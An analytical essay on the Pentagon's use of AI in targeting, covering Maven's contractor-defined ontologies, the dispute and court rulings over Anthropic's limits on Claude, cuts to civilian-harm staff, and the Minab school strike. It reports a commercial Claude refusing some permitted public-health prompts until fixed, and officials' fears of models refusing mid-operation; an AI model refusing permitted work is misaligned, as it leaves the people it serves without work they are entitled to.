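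The Army has a good reason to recruit such people because it is short of officers who understand the technology. But it risks hearing mostly from people who think it moves too slowly, which is a greater concern than Sankar steering a contract to Palantir. Sankar has said that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China because of too much regulation and bureaucracy. He may sincerely believe this, as Air Force officers believed in the missile gap, but both he and they proposed buying more of what their own organisations supplied.

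### Who defines a threat

Maven can label something a threat, or a unit ready for battle, only if someone has defined those terms in its software. These definitions together are called an ontology. Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, argues that contractors own the definitions as intellectual property and can change them without notice. AI makes the changes harder to track. A coding assistant that tidies up a program might merge two categories that officers treat differently.

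In Kamien's hypothetical example, engineers have one enemy in mind when they set a threshold for signs of an approaching crisis. A different enemy then moves its forces in a way that an experienced analyst recognises as preparation for war, but the system still shows green. The analyst can't show her commander where the system's assumptions differ from hers, because the definitions are proprietary. By contrast, George Kistiakowsky could criticise the nuclear war plan in 1960 for counting only blast, because the planners had to show him their method.

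Kamien discloses that he runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming software, so he could gain if the Pentagon took control of the definitions away from platform makers. He doesn't identify a real case where a supplier's definition misled a commander, and the joint development at XVIII Airborne Corps suggests that some officers had a say in how Maven worked. Still, his main remedy seems worth adopting. He wants the government to own the definitions, log every change, and set a date for rechecking each important entry. If a target database listed a building as a military site, planners couldn't use the entry after that date until somebody had confirmed that the building hadn't become a school.

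Congress has given the Pentagon's chief data officer the job of setting baseline definitions. According to Kamien, that work hasn't yet reached the command platforms that most need it.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Palantir's platform also included Anthropic's language model, Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed its own agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The two prohibited uses were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

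Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to follow these terms because it had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, treats both limits as undisputed.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit every lawful use. Hegseth soon extended this demand to all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

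The Pentagon held that no company should restrict lawful military operations. Elected leaders and the officers under them are accountable for decisions about war, while a software company answers to its owners. If every supplier set its own conditions, a commander might have to check several contracts before acting. Models can also refuse requests because of how their makers trained them. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked on a fix. The military used a different version, but a refusal during a battle could lead to deaths.

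The dispute intensified after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei later said the company had never objected to particular operations.

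On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. These threats seem inconsistent, since he would be treating Claude as both dangerous and indispensable.

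Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that this label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Officials then allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from military systems. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon used Claude in the February strikes on Iran to analyse intelligence and identify targets.

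### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had invoked two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the first designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Strikes down the first designation and the wider bans |
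| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the second designation, 2–1 |

By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government was left with distrust of Anthropic, based largely on the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She added that the Pentagon is free to pick another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

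The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't rely on an old version for ever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

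Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", imply deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's point about new versions is stronger than the abandoned claim about secret access, because training changes what a model will refuse. But it applies to every AI supplier, so it doesn't explain why only Anthropic received the label. The majority could reply that a company that insists on limits in its contract is more likely to build them into its model. That is possible, but Anthropic had said openly what it wouldn't allow, and an open refusal gives the Pentagon time to find another supplier.

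On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Both courts have left the Pentagon free, whoever wins, to stop buying from a company whose limits it dislikes.

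### How quickly others took over

By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to others. Michael said that all the work on Maven had switched months earlier. He told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whoever supplied it. He also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster than both. Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, so he had an incentive to call the switch a success. Even if he is right about speed and what users prefer, neither shows which model gives the best advice.

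The switch shows that a language model inside Maven is fairly easy to replace. Maven would be much harder to remove, because it holds the data, the target lists and the officers' own applications. Palantir therefore has more bargaining power than the AI companies whose models run in Maven, and could use it to insist on limits if it wanted to.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and xAI had each signed an agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, like Anthropic's. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of these contracts, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "enhance military decision making", among other aims.

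Outsiders can't yet compare the exact limits these rivals accepted. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, and by September the government had released only OpenAI's contract for classified networks. But Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the same concerns. Any company that has signed since his January order has presumably accepted all lawful uses.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, who wrote in a personal capacity. Technology trade associations and a group of retired senior officers also filed briefs.

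Simple arithmetic shows why one company's refusal achieves so little. Suppose each supplier would refuse a particular use with probability r, whatever the others did. With n suppliers, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − rⁿ.

| Chance that each supplier refuses | One supplier | Eight suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 57% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

By May 2026, the Pentagon had cleared eight AI companies for its most secret networks. Buying from several is sensible because the best model changes every few months, but it also removes most of any one supplier's power to object. The companies watch each other, so seeing Anthropic punished may make the rest less willing to refuse, while an agreed industry standard could lead them to refuse together.

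### Do suppliers follow, amplify or restrain?

Suppliers have mainly reinforced what the military already wanted. The Pentagon started Maven, and commanders were complaining about slow targeting long before Palantir had a product for it. The companies then made faster targeting cheap and widely available, lobbied, and lent executives to the Army. Their revenue grows with the number of users, and the Pentagon counts users as one of its measures of success. Neither side therefore has much reason to ask whether some headquarters would plan better with less software or more time.

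Two companies have tried restraint. Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, and Anthropic kept its two prohibitions. The work continued without them, and Google now supplies the Pentagon again. Anthropic says its stand cost it billions of dollars in business, and other companies' boards have probably noticed. If Anthropic's limits had held, they might have greatly affected autonomous weapons and surveillance, but they would have changed little about ordinary planning with Maven, in which officers approve the targets. Neither prohibition covered how carefully those officers estimate civilian deaths or retaliation.

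The same commercial motive could improve these estimates if the Pentagon paid for better ones. Palantir would presumably be glad to sell a feature that flags outdated entries on a target list or compares predicted civilian deaths with later counts. A supplier that insisted on such features could lose the contract to one that didn't. Congress could prevent this by passing a law that requires them from every supplier.

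## The Iran campaign and the staff who assess civilian harm

For about two years, the Pentagon funded better estimates of civilian harm. Under a plan from August 2022, it hired specialists, wrote rules and opened a centre to help commanders foresee harm to civilians and learn from it. Most of this work had stopped by 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. On the first morning, missiles that were almost certainly American hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The most likely cause is an old database entry that listed the building as military. People disagree about what part AI played in the mistake. The Pentagon is now testing AI as a faster way to assess danger to civilians.

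### What the 2022 plan was for

Between 2013 and 2022, nine studies looked at how US forces harmed civilians and what they could do about it. The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan adopted 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog.

The planning actions mentioned in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) include real-time maps of where civilians are and deeper analysis of the risks to them. Commands would also train officers to notice their own biases and use red teams, independent groups that challenge a plan or the identification of a target. After an attack, special cells would assess whether it had harmed civilians. A shared data platform would store their findings so that commands could learn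 from each other's mistakes. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required by law, would lend its experts to commands that had none.

The plan assigned people to estimate harm and to go back and check, which are two of the four tests of adequate weight. But the Pentagon judged the plan by the number of actions completed. In 2024, GAO found that some officials didn't know what would count as an improvement. It recommended setting goals for the plan's effects, but the Pentagon rejected that recommendation. The Pentagon was thus using completed actions as a proxy for fewer civilian deaths, even though a command could have completed all its actions without preventing any.

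### Delays before the cuts

The schedule was unrealistic. When the Pentagon released the plan on 25 August 2022, 26 of its 133 actions were due by the end of September, and 99 were due within 13 months.

The DoD Office of Inspector General found several causes of delay unrelated to later cuts. Officials from 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. A steering committee of senior leaders didn't name an office responsible for each action until December 2024, in the plan's final year, and for some actions it named only a broad group such as "combatant commands". Offices reported their own progress in a tracking tool that one official called incomplete and inaccurate. By February 2025, only five of the ten major commands involved had drafted their own policies on civilian harm, and only three could show that their war plans even partly covered the civilian environment.

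One gap the inspectors found was directly related to mistaken targets. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, hadn't set a standard for how certain intelligence must be before a commander treats a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that it had provided common wording, which was all the plan required. Without a standard, two commands could mean different things when they said they were confident they had identified a target.

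The inspectors still judged that seven of the 11 objectives were mostly complete in February 2025 and four partly complete, although their appendix lists six and five. They rated an objective mostly complete when more than half of its actions were mostly complete, and an action could qualify if most of the offices involved were on track. An objective could therefore be rated mostly complete before any of the work was finished. This may explain why the data platform's objective received that rating even though users who tested the platform found it unusable.

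| Objective | Status in February 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Partly complete | Held no more meetings |
| Center of Excellence | Mostly complete | Lost staff and leaders |
| Avoiding mistaken targets | Partly complete | Army stopped funding red-team instructors |
| Reporting and data platform | Mostly complete | Army stopped development |
| Dedicated staff | Mostly complete | Commands reassigned many of them |

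By the end of September 2025, when the plan's last phase ended, the Pentagon had fully achieved none of the 11 objectives.

### A programme that stopped without a decision

In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the secretary of the Army each sent Hegseth proposals to shrink or abolish the Center. The Army also wanted to drop the whole plan and the department's instruction on civilian harm. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center, and in June it proposed a budget that cut the programme's funding and posts.

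Allam writes that the administration ended the programme in 2025. This was true in practice, but Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, and the laws remained in force. Commands stopped the work anyway because they expected cuts. One official told the DoD Office of Inspector General that their command had given up most of its staff and duties in this area by March 2025. Another didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. Both reactions make sense for an official with a limited budget. Together, they dismantled much of the programme before anyone had formally cancelled it. Congress and the public therefore had no order to examine, and no official had to sign a statement of the risks.

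The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes the Center's unreleased annual report. The Center had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year, seven civilians and two service members. Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, went from a team of ten to one person, according to its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper. The Center was supposed to spare commands from keeping their own experts, but with both cut, neither could make up for the other's losses. After the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, the monitoring group Airwars tried to send Southern Command evidence of civilian casualties and learned that the command had no way to handle it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the evidence to the Center, but officials told The Intercept that the Center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents.

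### How the Pentagon defends the changes

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied to the inspectors in December 2025 that the department was obeying both relevant laws. He wrote that it had named a senior official for civilian casualties, as one law requires, and that the Center still had full-time staff, as the other requires. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, but thought the Center and the policy should reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction". He expected a review of the Center by the end of January 2026 and a review of the policy by the end of that year.

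The DoD Office of Inspector General replied that naming an official isn't enough, because the law also requires that official to oversee specific work, such as recording data and investigating allegations. By law, the Center has nine purposes, and the abandoned data platform was meant to serve three of them. The office left both of its recommendations open.

A better argument for the cuts than Colby's is that the law of armed conflict applied before 2022, and military lawyers and targeting specialists still enforce it. The plan added committees and tracking tools, but its results came late and it had no measure of lives saved. A new defence secretary could reasonably doubt that continuing it would help civilians, and might prefer to leave the matter to commanders.

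But the objections came largely from the commanders' own staff. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspectors that losing these people would raise the risk of civilian casualties, failed strikes, damaged alliances and longer conflicts, and that striking the wrong target wastes munitions. These officials may have wanted to protect their jobs, though some had little to do with the programme. A leader who thought the plan too bureaucratic could have cut the committees and kept the analysts.

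### One investigation and 13,629 munitions

According to The Intercept, Cooper said in May 2026 that he knew of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" that US forces had used against Iran. He also said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

The first statement can sound like a claim of extraordinary precision or an admission of neglect. By itself it supports neither. If each harmful munition caused a separate incident, one investigation would be consistent with very different amounts of harm:

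| Munitions that harmed civilians | Number of incidents | Share under investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | All |
| 0.1% | 14 | 1 in 14 |
| 1% | 136 | 1 in 136 |
| 3% | 409 | 1 in 409 |

The number of investigations depends on how often US forces harmed civilians, how many of those cases anyone noticed, and how many led to a formal inquiry. A count of "active" investigations leaves out any that had already closed. Central Command may also have looked at other reports in the short initial reviews that come before a formal investigation. The number of munitions does not equal the number of strikes, since several missiles may hit one site.

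Cooper's second statement is more informative, because a command that can't check reports will open few investigations however many civilians it has killed. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran, though Israeli forces may have caused some of them. The top row of the table is therefore very unlikely, but nobody can say which of the other rows is closest to the truth. Two months later, Central Command told The Intercept it had no new information. In terms of the four tests, almost nobody was comparing the estimates made before these strikes with what happened.

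The Pentagon still counts civilian deaths. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the official total for 2025, which excludes deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in Yemen alone during the 52-day campaign there in spring 2025. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, which can be wrong, and the military can't see inside every building it hits. Explaining the difference would require people with time to compare the two lists case by case.

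### The morning of 28 February

The bombing of Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the provincial governor said that missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school an hour later. The school is on the same block as buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. In a legal analysis, Just Security treats the navy buildings as a lawful target and calls the status of the school building the key factual dispute.

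Reuters found signs in satellite images of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. One explosion destroyed the school. The pattern suggests a planned attack on a whole compound rather than a single stray missile.

Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Other counts for the school exceed 170. A United Nations fact-finding mission found that this strike and another together killed at least 178 civilians (The New Indian Express, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026).

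Video shows a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting buildings near the site of the attack. President Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no US official has produced evidence that it does. US officials told the New York Times that military investigators had found the United States responsible for the attack, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). As of June, the US government would say publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an IRGC base.

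### From a database entry to a missile

US forces usually prepare a strike on a fixed target in stages. Intelligence analysts keep a database entry for each site, with its coordinates and what they believe it is used for. When a war plan calls for attacks on, say, coastal naval units, planners search the database for matching sites and propose them as targets. Other analysts vet the intelligence, and lawyers and operations officers check that each target is lawful and not on the no-strike list. Specialists then choose a weapon and an aiming point, and estimate the danger to civilians nearby. A commander approves the strike, and a crew loads the coordinates into a missile.

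If the first entry wrongly lists a school as part of a base, a staff can carry out the later steps correctly and still destroy the school. The building probably won't be on the no-strike list, because the people who compile the list also think it is part of the base. The civilian-harm estimate will cover the neighbouring houses but may treat the classrooms as part of the target. Vetting should catch the mistake, but only if someone looks at evidence newer than the entry.

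The New York Times first reported that outdated targeting data may have been to blame at Minab, and two anonymous sources later told Reuters the same. Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, a summary of another outlet's article, attributes the error to a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still classified the building as military after it had become a school. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed this.

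Newer evidence was easy to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Google Earth images from as early as 2017 show an outdoor play area. The school had a website, and its name appeared in Iranian business listings. At ten minutes per target, ten people could have checked all of the campaign's roughly 13,000 targets against public maps and websites in less than six weeks. Many targets surely became known only during the war, and most mistakes would be harder to spot than this one, but such a check would find a building like a school beside a naval base.

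At a briefing on 10 March, Hegseth accused Iran of firing missiles from schools and hospitals. Even if some Iranian units did this, it wouldn't explain the Minab strike unless the planners knew the building was a school.

### People and stale data, or too much speed?

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* takes its title from its sources' view. The military mostly uses AI to find moving or unknown targets, whereas the IRGC compound was a fixed site that analysts already knew about. On this account, the school was hit because some people failed to update an entry and others failed to question it, not because an algorithm picked it out.

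The dates support this view. If the play area was there in 2017, the building was a school at least three years before the Army first tried the Maven Smart System. The strike also came in the war's first hour, so planners had almost certainly chosen the target beforehand, not in a rush to keep up with the campaign. The dates also count against blaming the 2025 staff cuts for the faulty entry, which was out of date long before then.

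Critics of AI targeting point to Maven's part in the wider campaign. Klare reports that officials relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that it supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes. He argues that the Pentagon has shortened the path from data to strike without a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

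These two accounts are compatible, because Maven may have displayed or passed on the old entry without an AI model having judged the building. So Maven's ability to recognise objects probably has little to do with this strike. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fewer than 30% in bad weather. Those figures are worrying for moving targets, but at Minab the missiles seem to have hit the building that someone had chosen, and the mistake was about what the building was. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The public evidence doesn't show that the missile or the targeting software chose the school by itself.

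Speed could still have contributed before the war began. Software that lets a small staff prepare thousands of targets also leaves less time to check each one for outdated information. A larger staff working more slowly might have noticed the playground, but it might also have missed it, since US forces struck wrong buildings because of old data long before AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because their databases and maps hadn't recorded its move to a new building.

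On present evidence, stale data and weak human checking explain the Minab strike better than a failure of AI does. The most important open question about AI's role is how much the pace of target preparation weakened the checking. The Pentagon could answer much of that question by publishing when someone last reviewed the entry, who vetted the target and how long they had.

Hudson's rule wouldn't have prevented the Minab strike, because it would apply only after serious harm, but it might have prevented later ones. Pausing on the first afternoon to recheck similar entries would have delayed some attacks on real military sites, giving Iran time to move launchers or ships. For fixed buildings near homes and schools, the delay would often have made little military difference.

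Officials told Allam that the 2022 policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. That is plausible for the year as a whole but a guess for Minab, because red teams would have had to examine this particular target among thousands. However, the plan had been training people to ask whether a target matched the description in its entry, and the Army had stopped paying the instructors.

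### Where the inquiry stands

The military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the school's site, a US official told the Associated Press for its July reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An investigation opened in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military delayed a related intelligence review. That review matters most for the outdated entry because it could show whether entries for other sites are also outdated.

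The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings when members of Congress demanded them on 13 July, more than four months after the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). There are legitimate reasons to withhold parts of such a report, such as protecting intelligence sources and the rights of officers who might face charges, but they don't obviously prevent the Pentagon from saying whether the target entry was out of date.

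In its September conclusions, the UN mission accused the United States of "indiscriminate attacks" that killed civilians, according to *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026). The second strike hit a sports centre in Lamerd. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for Antiwar.com, says the mission believed US forces had intentionally targeted the school building and rejected the idea that they hit it by accident while attacking the base next door.

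Forces that aim at a building because an old entry lists it as military have targeted the building intentionally, but they haven't knowingly attacked a school. The mission found reasonable grounds for the war crime of an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that fails to distinguish military targets from civilians. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would need for a conviction.

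The mission's finding therefore doesn't rule out the outdated entry, but it undercuts the defence that such an entry excuses the strike, because attackers must do what is feasible to verify their targets. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) took up the legal question again in November in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, working from the available evidence.

### Can AI do the work of the missing staff?

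While the Pentagon was cutting the Center, the remaining staff developed software that might do some of the lost work. The Intercept describes two tools. One uses Maven to give commands a fuller picture of the civilians in an area, and a defence official said it offered a "better layer of protection". The other is a prototype assistant that adds data about civilians to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already uses. In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%. Several more Army units have asked for it.

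The exercise measured time, and The Intercept's account gives no figure for accuracy, such as how many schools the assistant missed compared with human analysts. It also doesn't show whether any commander changed a plan because of an assessment. The assistant analyses the civilian environment during operations, so it may not help much with finding out afterwards whom a strike killed.

A 97% reduction is still impressive, since it makes a task about 33 times as fast. If producing assessments were the whole job, one person with the assistant could produce more than three times as many as ten people without it. But someone also has to check each assessment, discuss it with the planners and follow up. To use invented numbers, suppose an assessment used to take 20 hours to produce and this other work took another 20. If the assistant sped up only the production, the total would fall from 40 hours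 to about 20.6, so one person could complete about twice as many assessments as before.

| Team | Hours to produce | Hours to check and follow up | Assessments per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people without AI | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Ten people with AI | 0.6 | 20 | 19 |
| One person with AI | 0.6 | 20 | 2 |
| One person with AI, under pressure to match the old team | 0.6 | 3.4 | 10 |

The assistant nearly doubles the output of the ten-person team. One person using it can either complete a fifth as many assessments as the old team or match the old team's output by spending about a sixth as long checking each one. Superiors who count assessments would see no difference between the first row and the last.

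AI looks most promising for catching the kind of mistake that probably caused the Minab strike. Software could compare every fixed target with recent satellite images, school directories and websites, which few staffs have time to do by hand. It would need sources other than the target database, or it would repeat the database's errors. If 65 of 13,000 entries were wrong, and the software found 90% of them but also wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones, it would produce about 705 warnings, of which about 58 would be real. At two hours per warning, checking them all would take one person about 35 weeks, or a team of ten about three and a half weeks. For a team of ten, that is a short time to spend before a planned campaign to find 58 mistaken targets.

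Those ten people would also need the power to take a building off the list. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's work on civilian harm assessments until the Pentagon forced him out, told The Intercept that the remaining staff still do good work but it has little influence on operations. A current official said the Center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes on Yemen. Another official thought Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed and funded Center. If so, more analysts or faster software would protect few civilians unless a commander had to answer their warnings before approving a strike.
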